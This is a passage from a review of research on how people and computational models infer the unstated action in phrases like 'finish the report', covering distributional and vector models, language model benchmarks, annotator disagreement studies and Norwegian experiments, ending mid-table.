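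The English sentences used five verbs: "arrive at", "cancel", "deny", "finish" and "hear". The organisers raised the share of coercions to about 30%. Of the 1,039 test items, 314 were coercions, and in 40 of these "finish" took a document as its object, as in "finish the report". The right answer for such a phrase was "coercion, from document to event", so programs did not have to identify whether the event was writing or reading.

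Only one team took part. Its program used WordNet, an electronic dictionary that sorts words into classes, and statistics from about eight million news documents. It correctly classified 96% of the items as selection or coercion, compared with 69% for a baseline that labeled every item "selection".

The test was easier than that score suggests. Each verb required only one type, such as an event for "finish", so the verb alone determined half the answer, which the program always got right. It then had to decide little more than whether a noun like "report" names an event. The organisers had also picked out the relevant sense of each verb by hand, so the program never had to recognise that "finish the table" can mean varnishing it. The English data had no sentences with "start", so it didn't test difficult phrases like "start the database". An Italian test set included "cominciare" ("begin"),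 but nobody submitted results for it.

### Choosing an action by similarity

Programs that named the action, like the model of Lapata and Lascarides, had relied on counts, and a count of zero can leave such a program without an answer. Zarcone, Utt and Padó (2012), in *Modeling covert event retrieval in logical metonymy*, had this problem in German even with a corpus of 884 million words. One of their test items was about whether a thief or a jeweller would smuggle a diamond or cut it, but neither noun appeared in the corpus as the subject of either verb.

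They got round the gaps with vectors. A word's vector is a list of numbers recording which other words it occurs with and in what grammatical relation. Verbs with similar subjects and objects have similar vectors, so a program can judge an unfamiliar combination by its resemblance to familiar ones. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the verbs that the corpus associates with the subject, and separately those it associates with the object. Each association gets a score, O · log(O/E), where O is how often the two words occur together and E is how often they would do so by chance.
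2. Combine each verb's two scores, by adding or multiplying them.
3. Keep the 20 verbs with the highest combined scores and average their vectors. The average is a prototype of the expected action.
4. Score each candidate action by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the prototype. A cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

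The following invented scores show the first two steps for "the auditor finished the report".

| Verb | With "auditor" | With "report" | Product | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| check | 6 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| approve | 4 | 5 | 20 | 9 |
| publish | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| interview | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Multiplying a verb's association scores for the two nouns favours verbs that suit both, so "check" and "approve" rank highest. Adding the scores would put "publish" first because a strong association with one noun would be enough, even though auditors seldom publish anything.

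For simplicity, suppose the program averages only the top two verbs, and each verb's vector has two numbers, which measure how strongly the verb is associated with "figures" and "story" as its object. If "check" is (8, 1) and "approve" is (6, 3), the prototype is their average, (7, 2). The candidate "verify" at (5, 3) has a cosine of 0.97 with the prototype, compared with 0.56 for "write" at (3, 9). "Verify" scores higher even if the corpus contains no example of an auditor verifying anything.

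Zarcone and colleagues tested the method on 48 choices between two actions, taken from the German experiments with bakers, children and icing. Each pair of actions appeared twice, with the same verb and object but a different subject, and the right answer depended on the subject. For example, it was spreading the icing for the baker and eating it for the child. A program that ignored the subject would get exactly half the choices right.

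The best vector version, which multiplied the scores, could answer 98% of the choices and got 70% of those right. The best version based on counts could answer only three quarters of the choices but got 75% of those right. If it picked one of the two options at random for the rest, it would get 69% right overall, about the same as the vector version's 70%.

Adding the first verb, such as "begin", lowered the accuracy of the count-based version and the multiplying vector version. Lapata and Lascarides had found that the first verb helps, but in this test the verb was the same whichever action was right, so it could only add noise.

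Where the vectors helped, they gave less weight to verbs that are merely common. The count-based program chose "drive" for both a chauffeur and a mechanic with a car, because the verb is so frequent. The chauffeur's prototype came from verbs such as "drive", "park" and "steer", while the mechanic's included "build" and "repair".

Both kinds of program failed to choose correctly between "unwrap" and "wrap" for a birthday child and a present. The corpus linked birthday children to assorted verbs, such as "boss around" and "blow out", which gave little help. Similarity is also a poor guide for this pair, since people wrap and unwrap the same things. "Create" and "delete" would raise the same difficulty for an agent that works with files, because verbs with opposite results can appear in nearly the same contexts.

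### Low fit as the trigger

*Fitting, Not Clashing! A Distributional Semantic Model of Logical Metonymy* (Zarcone, Lenci and colleagues, 2013) used vectors to study what triggers logical metonymy. The program averaged the vectors of a verb's 20 most typical objects and measured how close a new object's vector was to that average. It did not label nouns as things or events.

Zarcone and colleagues ran the model on the sentences from McElree's 2001 reading experiment. The misfit between verb and object, measured as 1 minus the cosine, averaged 0.48 for typical verbs such as "wrote the novel", 0.57 for less typical ones such as "read the novel", and 0.76 for phrases such as "finished the novel". People in the experiment had spent 360, 361 and 385 milliseconds, respectively, on the word after the object. Zarcone and colleagues concluded that a poor fit, rather than a separate check of types,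 slows the reader and triggers the search for an action.

The numbers are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. A program that learns the usual objects of "finish" learns that most of them are events, so it may pick up the difference in type without any label for it. Low fit also can't be enough to trigger coercion. "Disgusted the book", the nonsense phrase from the brain recordings, presumably fits badly too, and adding an action wouldn't make sense of it. A phrase with a missing action might also fit well. The typical objects of "start" probably include cars as well as fights, so "start the car" could fit well whether the speaker wants the engine running or the repairs begun.

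### What the Structured Distributional Model adds

Chersoni, Lenci and Blache (2017), in *Logical Metonymy in a Distributional Model of Sentence Comprehension*, used one model for both reading effort and the choice of action. They analysed "the author starts the book" as two linked events: the author starts some action, and the author does that action to the book. The program looked for the action that best suited both. It chose the typical action in 80% of the pairs from McElree's experiment and 78% of those from the 2002 experiment by Traxler and colleagues. When it used only the strength of events recorded in its corpora, these figures fell to 47% and 31%. Most of its success therefore came from similarity, which let it generalise to unrecorded events.

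*A Structured Distributional Model of Sentence Meaning and Processing* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2019) presents the later version, the Structured Distributional Model, which was built from about four billion words of text. The model stores events as a network in which each node is a word with its vector, and each link has a grammatical relation and a weight for how strongly the words go together. A sentence about a student reading a book in a library adds the whole event and partial ones, such as a student doing something to a book.

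As the program works through a sentence, it keeps two records. One is the sum of the vectors of the words so far, called the linguistic conditions (LC). The other, the active context (AC), holds what those words make likely. After "the student", the likely objects are books and research and the likely places are libraries and cafeterias. "Drinks" then brings in its own usual objects, and the design calls for re-ranking both lists against each other, so that coffee rises and books fall. (The version that Chersoni and colleagues tested re-ranked only the newly added words.)

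They did not try it on logical metonymy. Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Probabilistic, Distributional and Transformer-Based Models on Logical Metonymy Interpretation*, did so by scoring each candidate action e like this:

score(e) = cos(e, LC) + cos(e, AC)

Here LC is the sum of the subject's and object's vectors, and AC is the average vector of the verbs one would expect given the two nouns. The AC term works much like the 2012 prototype. The LC term raises the score of a verb whose vector is close to the nouns' vectors.

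A variant of the model also did well on ordinary metonymy. Pedinotti and Lenci (2020), in *Don't Invite BERT to Drink a Bottle*, tested whether programs represent "bottle" in "the guest tasted the bottle" as closer to "wine" than to a literal bottle. The variant succeeded on 87% of 509 items, against 41% for the language model BERT. The test involves inferring a different noun rather than a missing verb, so it is little evidence of how well a program would interpret "finish the report".

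### The comparison of 2020

Rambelli and colleagues compared the older methods with four language models that were new at the time: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. All four use the Transformer, the network design behind today's chat models, and were trained on large amounts of text to predict words. They were tiny by 2026 standards. The largest, GPT-2, had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

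On two of the four datasets, programs had to choose between a typical action and a plausible but less typical one. One dataset had 30 pairs from McElree's experiment, such as a chef who starts dinner by preparing or eating it, and the other had 36 from Traxler's, such as a dieter who resists eating or tasting a cake. The third dataset had 174 paraphrases that people had rated for Lapata and Lascarides, and programs were tested on how well their scores correlated with those ratings.

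Rambelli and colleagues created the fourth dataset by turning the McElree and Traxler sentences into 69 sentences with a blank, such as "The student began ___ the book late in the semester", and asking 30 people for the two most likely verbs for each. They kept the verbs that at least three people had given for a sentence, which left 285 combinations, and recorded each verb's share of the answers. For an architect who starts a house, "draw" made up 35% of the answers and "build" only 9%. They then measured how well the programs' scores correlated with these shares.

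Rambelli and colleagues also tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on sentences with a blank, such as "The architect finishes ___ house", and scored each candidate verb by its probability in the blank. GPT-2 predicts text only from left to right, so they compared the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "The chef starts cooking dinner". The count-based program and the vector programs learned from Wikipedia alone.

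The table gives the share of pairs each program got right and its correlations with the human data. Random guessing would score 0.50 on the pairs, and a perfect correlation would be 1.

| Program | McElree pairs | Traxler pairs | Ratings | Verbs people named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counts | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Vectors, added | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Vectors, multiplied | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
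| Structured Distributional Model | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| XLNet | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The count-based scores cover only the 19 of 30 McElree pairs and 21 of 36 Traxler pairs for which the program had data.

GPT-2 scored highest on the McElree pairs, at 0.87. But there were so few pairs that this meant 26 right against 23 for the Structured Distributional Model, and the difference wasn't statistically reliable. On the Traxler pairs, the Structured Distributional Model matched RoBERTa, which was trained on 160 gigabytes of text. The Structured Distributional Model also clearly beat the simpler vector programs, though they used the same Wikipedia text and vectors. In their later review, Chen and Yavaş conclude that the language models failed to do substantially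 better than simpler methods.

RoBERTa's correlation of 0.73 with the ratings is the exception. It was reliably higher than the Structured Distributional Model's 0.53, and close to the 0.74 that Lapata and Lascarides found when they compared individual raters with their group. But the absurd paraphrases in that dataset make a good correlation easier to get. Rambelli and colleagues also suspected that the wording of their test sentences for this dataset helped, because the blank came after "to", which a verb almost certainly follows.

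No program scored above 0.40 on the verbs that people had produced themselves. Lapata and Lascarides had reached 0.42 in 2003 on a similar task with partly different sentences. Nearly all the verbs in such a dataset are sensible, so a program must do more than reject nonsense to score well. It has to predict, for example, that more people will think of an architect drawing a house than building one.

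The way the language models were tested may also have lowered their scores. A sentence's probability depends on how common its nouns are, which doesn't matter when two sentences differ only in the verb but distorts a ranking across different sentences and could explain part of GPT-2's fall from 0.87 to 0.31. A more general problem is that filling in the blank measures how often people write the long form, such as "begins drinking the coffee", which Lapata and Lascarides had found to be a poor guide to the missing action. Changing the tense of the first verb or making the object plural did not consistently improve the results.

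### The read-or-write errors

Rambelli and colleagues also looked at which pairs the programs got wrong, leaving out the count-based program because it had skipped so many. The other seven all failed on the same five pairs.

| Sentence | Expected action | Action the programs preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The teenager starts the novel | read | write |
| The teenager begins the novel | read | write |
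| The worker begins the memo | read | write |
| The director starts the script | read | write |
| The editor finishes the newspaper | edit | write |

Four of the five are choices between reading and writing, the two events that Pustejovsky's 1991 theory left unranked. GPT-2 and RoBERTa got a few of these choices right that the Structured Distributional Model missed. But Rambelli and colleagues found that on many of the read-or-write pairs, people favored one verb over the other less strongly than usual, and they suggested that the distinction may not be easy for people either.

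The expected answer for the director may be wrong. When Frisson and McElree asked people about the same sentence, the most common answer was "writing", which was also the programs' answer. Rambelli and colleagues had checked that people named the expected verbs more often than the alternatives across each set of pairs, but that doesn't guarantee they did so for every pair.

Most people in McElree's study took a teenager with a novel to be reading it, so a close split among people can't explain the programs' mistake here. A likelier cause is the text they learned from, since encyclopedias and newspapers usually mention somebody beginning to write a novel rather than somebody beginning to read one. Nobody tested this explanation on these pairs, but it would account for seven rather different programs making the same mistake.

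Only the Structured Distributional Model got two other pairs right. It chose "braid" over "make" for a stylist who starts a braid, and "audit" over "do" for an auditor who begins the taxes. Rambelli and colleagues took this as a sign that the other programs favour vague verbs. The second choice matters more, since making a braid is braiding it, but doing someone's taxes is a different job from auditing them. Spelling may partly explain the model's success. Its score favours verbs whose vectors resemble those of the nouns, and the FastText vectors it used are built partly from the letters in a word, which would help "braid" match its identically spelled object and "audit" match "auditor".

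"The worker begins the memo" is the closest of these items to an office instruction. If the sentence describes someone at a desk, reading is the expected action, but an assistant told "begin the memo" would more plausibly have to write it. A program that always favours writing would then get the instruction right only because of that bias, and would also write when the user wanted the memo read. That mistake is worse than reading when the user wanted writing, because reading leaves the document unchanged.

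## People disagree about the missing action, 2020 to 2025

Rambelli and colleagues marked a program wrong for choosing "write" over "read", which makes sense only if people largely agree on the missing action. Elazar and colleagues found in 2020 that people often don't. They had planned to build a large dataset for training and testing programs, but gave up because the people they hired disagreed so much.

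### Two ways of asking the question

Elazar and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They accepted only experienced workers from English-speaking countries who had a perfect score on a test.

They first collected 200 sentences in which an aspectual verb came directly before its object, and asked two people per sentence to fill in the missing verb or answer that none was missing. For a sentence about a man who had "finished his studies", one person added "pursuing" or "doing", and the other added nothing. People also disagreed about whether a verb was missing from a sentence about a clothing chain that "began a second rebranding".

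"Studies" and "rebranding" name events, so under the linguistic definition neither phrase leaves out an action. Elazar and colleagues admit that the added verbs still make the sentences a little easier to understand, and that it is hard to explain to people what counts as "missing".

They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which shows how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

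A kappa of 0 means people agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. Here it was 0.18, even though Elazar and colleagues checked only whether each person had added a verb, not which verb. If people added a verb half the time, a kappa of 0.18 means the two answers matched for 59% of the sentences, compared with 50% by chance.

For their second attempt, Elazar and colleagues used natural language inference, a common task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took book sentences that named the action, such as "watching" in "finished watching Letterman" (a television talk show), and deleted that verb. Three people then compared the short version with the original. Each labeled the pair "contradiction" if they thought the two described different events, "neutral" if the events were the same but the original added information, and "entailment"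 if the events were the same and the original added nothing. Elazar and colleagues dropped any pair that any of the three found ungrammatical.

| Short version | Deleted verb | Labels from three people |
|---|---|---|
| We finished Letterman | watching | entailment, entailment, entailment |
| He finished a sip of coffee | taking | entailment, entailment, neutral |
| I would like to finish this movie | watching | entailment, entailment, contradiction |
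| It was Pike's idea to start these games | playing | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| The young man finished his case | pleading | entailment, neutral, contradiction |

They stopped after 76 pairs, when kappa was 0.24. Earlier projects that collected such labels in a similar way had reached 0.61 to 0.7. If people used the three labels equally often, two people would choose the same label about 49% of the time at a kappa of 0.24, and 74% to 80% of the time at 0.61 to 0.7.

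### Why the annotators disagreed

In the sentence about the case, a woman puts a sack of biscuits on a counter just as a young man "finished his case". Someone who pictures a legal case will think he finished pleading it and choose "entailment", while someone who pictures a briefcase may think he finished packing it and choose "contradiction". Elazar and colleagues think "neutral" is arguably the correct label because the short version allows both readings, but a person has to think of both to choose it.

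They believe this is what people find hard. Once readers settle on one scenario, they don't notice that there is another. Building up a meaning in this way is called construal, a term Sean Trott and colleagues apply to language technology in *(Re)construing Meaning in NLP* (2020). The explanation also fits the movie, which somebody could finish watching or finish making, and the games, which Pike may have invented or merely wanted to play.

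This doesn't fit the sip of coffee, where all three people surely pictured the same man drinking but disagreed over whether "taking" adds any information. That is a problem with the instructions, which were a few short questions. The questions also made "neutral" an awkward choice. To choose it, a person first had to say that both versions described the same event, and somebody who had thought of both the legal case and the briefcase couldn't honestly answer yes or no.

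The way the sentences were made probably lowered agreement too. Lapata and Lascarides had argued that writers leave the verb out when the action is obvious. Elazar and colleagues removed the verb from sentences in which the writer had kept it, so they may well have selected sentences in which the action was not obvious. Some of the results, such as "I started deep breaths", barely sound like English. But removing verbs can't be the whole cause of the low agreement, because agreement was no better on the 200 sentences whose writers had used no second verb.

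Elazar and colleagues also labelled some of the pairs themselves and report similarly low agreement, so careless workers are an unlikely cause. This is weaker evidence that the instructions were adequate, since experts who know the theory can still disagree about whether "taking" adds information. Elazar and colleagues suggested letting people discuss their answers, but didn't try it. Such discussions could test the scenario explanation by showing whether people change their answers once they hear about the briefcase.

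### Sentences from real text

Gietz and Beekhuizen (2022), in *Remodelling complement coercion interpretation*, used sentences from a large corpus of American English instead of artificial ones. They searched for "begin", "start", "end", "finish" and "complete" followed directly by a noun for a physical thing, left out "start the car" and similar phrases, and picked 300 sentences at random. About 19 people saw each sentence with some of the surrounding text and a blank, which they either filled with a verb or left empty.

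For 138 of the 300 sentences (46%), people most often left the blank empty. For the other 162, a median of only 55% of people gave the most common verb. Agreement varied widely from sentence to sentence.

| Phrase in the sentence | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| He finished the book in 1940 | writing (15 of 15) |
| When did I start guitar? | playing (14 of 19), learning (4) |
| The technicians completed the X-ray | taking (6 of 20), blank (5), analyzing (3) |
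| Tyla finished Julienne's hair | braiding (4 of 19), combing (4), tying (3) |
| Lordier began the painting with a very light sketch | blank (12 of 19), drawing (2) |

Gietz and Beekhuizen think that readers often don't settle on a particular event, and name one only because the task asks for it. They reject the idea that people disagree because they picture different scenarios. In the sentence about Lordier, the interesting part is how the painting began, so readers have no reason to decide between drawing and sketching. Another example is a computer manual's congratulations to the reader on having completed a "textured picture". Only four of 15 people gave the most common verb, "paint", but 11 gave some verb of making, including "edit", "design" and "render". On this account, the 11 agree about what happened and differ only in their choice of word.

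Their account explains the Tyla and picture examples well. It explains the guitar and X-ray examples less well, because playing an instrument differs from learning it, and taking an X-ray and analyzing it are separate steps that different people may carry out. Elazar and colleagues' explanation fits those two examples at least as well.

The 46% also overstates how often people have no action in mind. The instructions were to leave the blank empty if no verb came to mind within a few seconds. The search also let through phrases such as "Liberia has started the long road back from war", in which the road is a figure of speech and there is no obvious action to supply. But impatience can't explain why people treated similar objects so differently. Only 1 of 15 people left the blank empty when an artist "began a second mural", compared with 12 of 19 for Lordier's painting.

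*Two measures for complement coercion interpretation* (2022), a second study by the same two linguists, complicates their argument. People supplied a verb more often when the phrase appeared in some types of clause than in others. But when the linguists showed people a verb and asked whether it followed from the sentence, the type of clause made no such difference. Someone who leaves a blank empty may therefore still accept "drawing" when someone else suggests it, so an empty blank doesn't prove that they had no event in mind.

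### Programs trained on divided answers

Gietz and Beekhuizen also tested programs on half of their sentences. BERT, the language model that Rambelli and colleagues had tested, was the best at naming verbs. A version that could also leave the blank empty matched the most common answer for 68% of the sentences on which at least 55% of people had agreed on a verb, but for only 40% of those where the top verb was less popular. Many of its wrong answers were close in meaning to the most common one. For a gardening text that advised readers to "start seeds in pots", eight of 20 people said "sow", and BERT's answer, "grow", was marked wrong.

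They then sorted all the verbs into three categories, creating, consuming and everything else, and scored only the category. BERT now scored 63% where agreement was high and 65% where it was low. Some of the improvement on the low-agreement sentences must come from having fewer options, and each group had only about 40 sentences. Still, the gap disappeared, which suggests that many of the disagreements were more about wording than substance.

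The three kinds would separate reading a report from writing one. They would not help much in choosing between actions of the same kind, because Gietz and Beekhuizen count editing, printing and designing a picture all as making it. These differences may matter little to a reader, but an assistant that printed a report when it should have edited it would have done the wrong job.

Ye, Jezek and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Logical Metonymy through Dense Paraphrasing*, kept the goal of naming a specific verb but changed the training. They trained BERT further on dense paraphrases, which are versions of a sentence that spell out what the original leaves unsaid, such as "Alex enjoyed drinking her coffee" for "Alex enjoyed her coffee". They then had it fill in the hidden part of such sentences. The extra training improved the results substantially, though they call these results preliminary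 and the task still challenging. A program can learn from such examples which verb a paraphrase is likely to contain, but if 19 people would have written ten different paraphrases, training on one of them teaches the program one person's choice.

### How much context settles

Radaelli and colleagues found that, in Norwegian, language models generally choose the missing action better with more context. More context might also help people agree, by ruling out some of the scenarios they imagine. Two experiments tested whether it increases agreement on a related question, namely whether an event has reached its end.

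In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) asked 108 people about short phrases such as "boil an egg". Participants used a slider, from a certain no to a certain yes, to judge whether "I boiled an egg" must be true if "I was boiling an egg" is true. Boiling an egg is an accomplishment, and a cook can stop before it is done, so the textbook answer is no. For many such phrases, people were split or mostly said yes. Pruś and colleagues suspected that people said yes because they couldn't imagine anyone leaving an egg half-boiled.

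*World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity* (2025) described what interrupted each event, such as a camping stove running out of fuel or a bird stealing a strawberry. About 50 people judged each of 44 phrases. For events that happen in an instant, such as catching a ball, the answers moved towards "no" in all but one case. For accomplishments, which take time to complete, they moved towards "no" in only about half the cases.

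For some accomplishments, most people had already said no, so the answers could not change much. Few people think that someone who "was writing a novel" must have written one. But people remained divided over "read a book" even when the speaker had lost interest and never finished the last chapter. Pruś and colleagues explain that "I read a book" can mean reading the whole book or just spending time on it, and a reader can choose the second meaning despite the missing chapter. With "walk up a mountain", the answer may depend on whether the listener is a casual hiker or a serious mountaineer.

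People can still disagree in this way even when they all know the missing action. Suppose a colleague is asked to read a report and stops before the appendix. Some people will say the colleague has read the report and others will say the job is unfinished, and no further detail about what happened will settle the disagreement.

Pruś and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, the same questions 100 times at each of three settings. With the interruptions added, it almost always answered no for the accomplishments, even some that still divided people, such as boiling a lobster. The exception was "read a book", for which it went from never answering yes to answering yes about 85% of the time once the text mentioned the unread chapter. A dataset with one correct answer per question would give the model credit for most of its unanimous answers, although people's answers varied much more.

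### What an accuracy score measures

Researchers usually score programs by treating the most common human answer as correct. For Julienne's hair, "braid" and "combing" each got four votes, but the dataset lists "braid" as the top answer. One more respondent could have changed the correct answer and the score of every program that chose either verb.

Researchers often assume that a program can't do better than the rate at which people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, use simulations to argue against this, and the answers about Julienne's hair show why they are right. The answers were so scattered that two people picked at random from the 19 would have agreed only about 9% of the time. A program that always said "braiding" would match a randomly chosen person 21% of the time. It would also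 score 100% against the recorded answer, though that score doesn't show that people disagreed.

A high score against pooled answers means more when the question has a true answer. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats such a score as a lower limit on how often a program is right about the true answer. That makes sense for a question such as whether a scan shows a fracture, where people's mistakes partly cancel out. In the story about Tyla, nothing in the sentence makes braiding true and combing false. The dataset imposes a single correct answer, so a program's accuracy measures how well it predicts which answer won the vote.

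Some of the disagreement may be noise. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues propose estimating how consistently each person answers, so that researchers can separate stable opinions from slips. Programs that detect abusive comments often score well but disappoint the people who use them, partly because ordinary scores hide disagreement between people. Neither Elazar and colleagues nor Gietz and Beekhuizen report asking anyone about the same sentence twice, so it is unclear how many people who wrote "combing" would have written "braiding" the next day.

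For one of their datasets, Rambelli and colleagues compared a program's probabilities with the share of people who gave each verb, which avoids assuming that only one verb is right. This is probably the fairest test available for descriptions. For a command, though, the right action is the one the user wanted, and other people's answers can't show which one that is. If all 19 people filled in "finish the report" with "writing" but the user wanted it proofread, a program that wrote a new section would get full marks for doing the wrong thing.

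## Language models and the effect of context, 2022 to 2026

Starting in 2022, researchers asked language models to name the missing action and tested whether extra context improved the answers. It usually did, although it sometimes led a model towards an action that made no sense with the object. Almost all the models tested were small or are now old, so the results are poor evidence about the assistants people use today.

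### Surprisal in GPT-2

Gu (2022), in *Measure More, Question More*, gave five models from the GPT-2 family the sentences from the earlier reading experiments and measured the surprisal of the object. In the first set, a secretary "began", "typed" or "read" the memo. For all five models, the surprisal of "the memo" was higher after "began" than after "typed" or "read", with no reliable difference between the latter two. The models seemed to be reacting to the action that "began" leaves unstated.

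Two follow-ups undermined that reading. For four of the five models, "the puzzle" was about as surprising after "saw" as after "started", although only "started the puzzle" leaves an action out. The high surprisal therefore seems to come from nouns that name things, whether or not an action is left out. In the last set, surprisal was highest for "astonished the article", lower for "began the article" and lowest for "wrote the article". The models may have processed coercion as mild nonsense. Surprisal is a single number, so it could hardly have distinguished coercion from nonsense, whereas the brain recordings could distinguish them by place and time. Some later papers, including Im and Lee's, cite Gu's first result but leave out the follow-ups.

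### Asking for the missing action in words

A high surprisal doesn't show which action a model would supply. In *Neural Generative Models and the Parallel Architecture of Language*, Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 for the action directly. For example, they gave it a sentence about a writer who finished a novel and asked what the writer had finished doing.

When the prompt also contained two unrelated questions with answers, GPT-3 gave the verb people used most often 37% of the time. When the two examples were of the same kind as the question, it gave that verb 69% of the time and one of people's three most common verbs 85% of the time. Two examples can't teach a model much about writers and novels, so GPT-3 presumably had most of the knowledge already and needed the examples to see what kind of answer to give. Rambelli and colleagues deliberately chose a version of GPT-3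 that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback.

Some of the remaining errors came from ignoring the subject. For a publisher who began a novel, GPT-3 answered "writing" instead of "publishing", apparently because "write" and "novel" often occur together.

Im and Lee questioned Microsoft's Copilot, a chat system that ran on GPT-4, about the sentence "John began the book". Copilot gave reading and writing as interpretations. When Im and Lee added that John was an editor, it answered editing. When they described a box of chocolates with one shaped like a book, it answered eating. Without the chocolates, it had listed eating first among impossible interpretations. It was less accurate about which events "begin" allows, and accepted "John began to obtain the book" although obtaining something happens in an instant. These are single answers without statistics, and Im and Lee note that Copilot's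 replies changed a little each time they asked. The answers are useful examples of what a chat system could do in 2024, but they can't show how often it would do it.

### A larger test in Norwegian

Radaelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality and Event Retrieval in Complement Coercion*, ran a much larger test on 17 Norwegian language models, ranging from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. Some were BERT-like models, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides, and the others predicted the next word from the words before it.

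Norwegian speakers can begin "the book", "on the book" or "with the book", a choice that English mostly lacks. An earlier corpus study found that "on" tends to be used when the action is making the thing, while "with" leaves the action more open. The construction is rare in any form. The study found only about 1,500 cases in 80,000 sentences that had a suitable verb and grammar.

The test combined 90 nouns with four verbs ("begin", "start", "continue" and "finish") and the three constructions, which gave 1,080 items. The nouns named food, texts, clothing, everyday objects, parts of buildings, and entertainment such as graffiti. The subject was always Kim, a gender-neutral name. Each item had two sentences, such as "Kim began on the essay" and "What Kim began to do was to ___". Radaelli and colleagues recorded the model's five most probable verbs for the blank.

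Following Spalek and Sæbø's analysis, they accepted any verb that described an accomplishment, rather than checking for expected answers from a list. Both "write" and "read" were therefore right for the essay. They rejected "have" because it describes a state, and "give" because giving is instantaneous.

The simpler of their two measures is the share of items for which the model's first verb was right. The other rewards a model for placing right verbs above wrong ones. For each item they calculated the average precision (AP):

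AP = P(1) · ΔR(1) + P(2) · ΔR(2) + … + P(5) · ΔR(5)

P(k) is the share of the first k verbs that are right, and ΔR(k) is how much the verb in place k adds to the share of all the right verbs found so far. Suppose a model lists "write, take, read, get, give" for the essay, and the only right verbs are "write" and "read". Each adds one half, so the AP is 1 · ½ + ⅔ · ½, or about 0.83. For the list "take, write, get, read, give", the AP would be ½ · ½ + ½ · ½, or 0.5. The model's final score is the mean AP over all items.

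For comparison, Radaelli and colleagues built a baseline from a large Norwegian corpus. It ranked verbs by how much more often they occur with the noun than chance would predict:

PMI(verb, noun) = log [ P(verb, noun) / (P(verb) · P(noun)) ]

The baseline ignores both Kim and the aspectual verb. A model that can't beat it may only be reproducing which verbs go with which nouns.

The baseline's first verb was right for 47% of the items, and six of the 17 models did better. The best, NorLlama-3B, got 67%, with an average precision of 0.71 against the baseline's 0.59. Size alone didn't decide the results. Of two models with the same design and 7 billion parameters, the one trained only on Norwegian got 29%, and the one trained on English first got 54%.

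NorLlama-3B's score also depended on the verb. The table gives the share of items for which its first guess was right.

| Verb | "the book" | "with the book" | "on the book" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| start | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| begin | 72% | 81% | 71% |
| continue | 57% | 56% | 46% |
| finish | 61% | 69% | 53% |

Radaelli and colleagues think "begin" and "start" were easier because Norwegians use them this way more often. That is plausible, and it makes the low scores for "finish" limited evidence about English, where the verb is more flexible. Norwegians often name the action and add a word for "ready", as in "iron the shirt ready", and earlier work had found that their verb for "finish" takes only a narrow range of objects, mainly texts. Some of the test sentences with that verb were probably ones that few Norwegians would ever say.

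### What counted as a right answer

Radaelli and colleagues counted any accomplishment that fitted as right, so NorLlama-3B's 67% does not measure how often it understood a sentence as the speaker meant it. They even accepted "eat" for a book, because a story about a goat could make it true. Their rule has an advantage, since people often disagree about the missing verb and a single expected answer would hide that.

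The model could also score well with very general verbs. Its 5,400 guesses contained only 68 different verbs, and five of them ("make", "put", "take", "get" and "give") made up two thirds of the total. "Make" was the only one of the five that counted as an accomplishment. It fits a pizza, a sculpture or a song, so it gives someone almost no information about what is left to do on a report. About 720 of the model's first guesses were right. "Make" appeared 969 times, often enough to account for all of them, but the published totals don't show how often it was the first guess.

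The wording of the second sentence may have made the task harder for the models. "What Kim began to do was to ___" doesn't repeat the noun, so a verb that needs no object can complete it. One of the BERT-like models often guessed "laugh", "dance" and "wait", which are grammatical in Norwegian but don't describe what Kim did to the essay. Neither this study nor its successor reports how Norwegian speakers filled the same blanks, a comparison that would have shown how much of the difficulty came from the sentences.

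Radaelli and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of grammar, because the scores changed only slightly between "the book", "with the book" and "on the book". Their measure can't settle this, because a model that switched from "read" to "write" when given "on" would be using the cue that the corpus study described, but its score would stay the same.

They also found that NorLlama-3B's surprisal was higher in the coerced sentences than in sentences that named an action, such as "Kim read the book". But the named action was always the accomplishment most strongly linked to the noun, which made the noun easy to predict. The early reading experiments had the same weakness, and Gu's follow-ups had already shown why it matters.

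### Adding context

For their second study, Radaelli and colleagues kept the 1,080 items and added three versions of each, making 4,320 in all. In the essay example, every version hints at translating:

- **A more informative subject.** "The interpreter began on the essay."
- **Words after the object.** "Kim began on the essay with the help of the dictionary."
- **A sentence beforehand.** Kim wants to publish a new work in another language for a French newspaper, and then "Kim began on the essay."

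Averaged over the three kinds of context, 16 of the 17 models gave more right first guesses with context than without it, though three of them gained no more than two percentage points. The exception was NorLlama-3B, the best model without context. The table shows how often the first guess was right for each of the four models that Radaelli and colleagues studied in more detail.

| Model | No context | Subject | Words after | Sentence before |
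|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NorLlama-3B | 67% | 67% | 55% | 61% |
| NorBERT2 | 34% | 65% | 51% | 71% |
| NorBERT3-small | 55% | 70% | 61% | 76% |
| NorGPT-3B | 42% | 54% | 53% | 57% |

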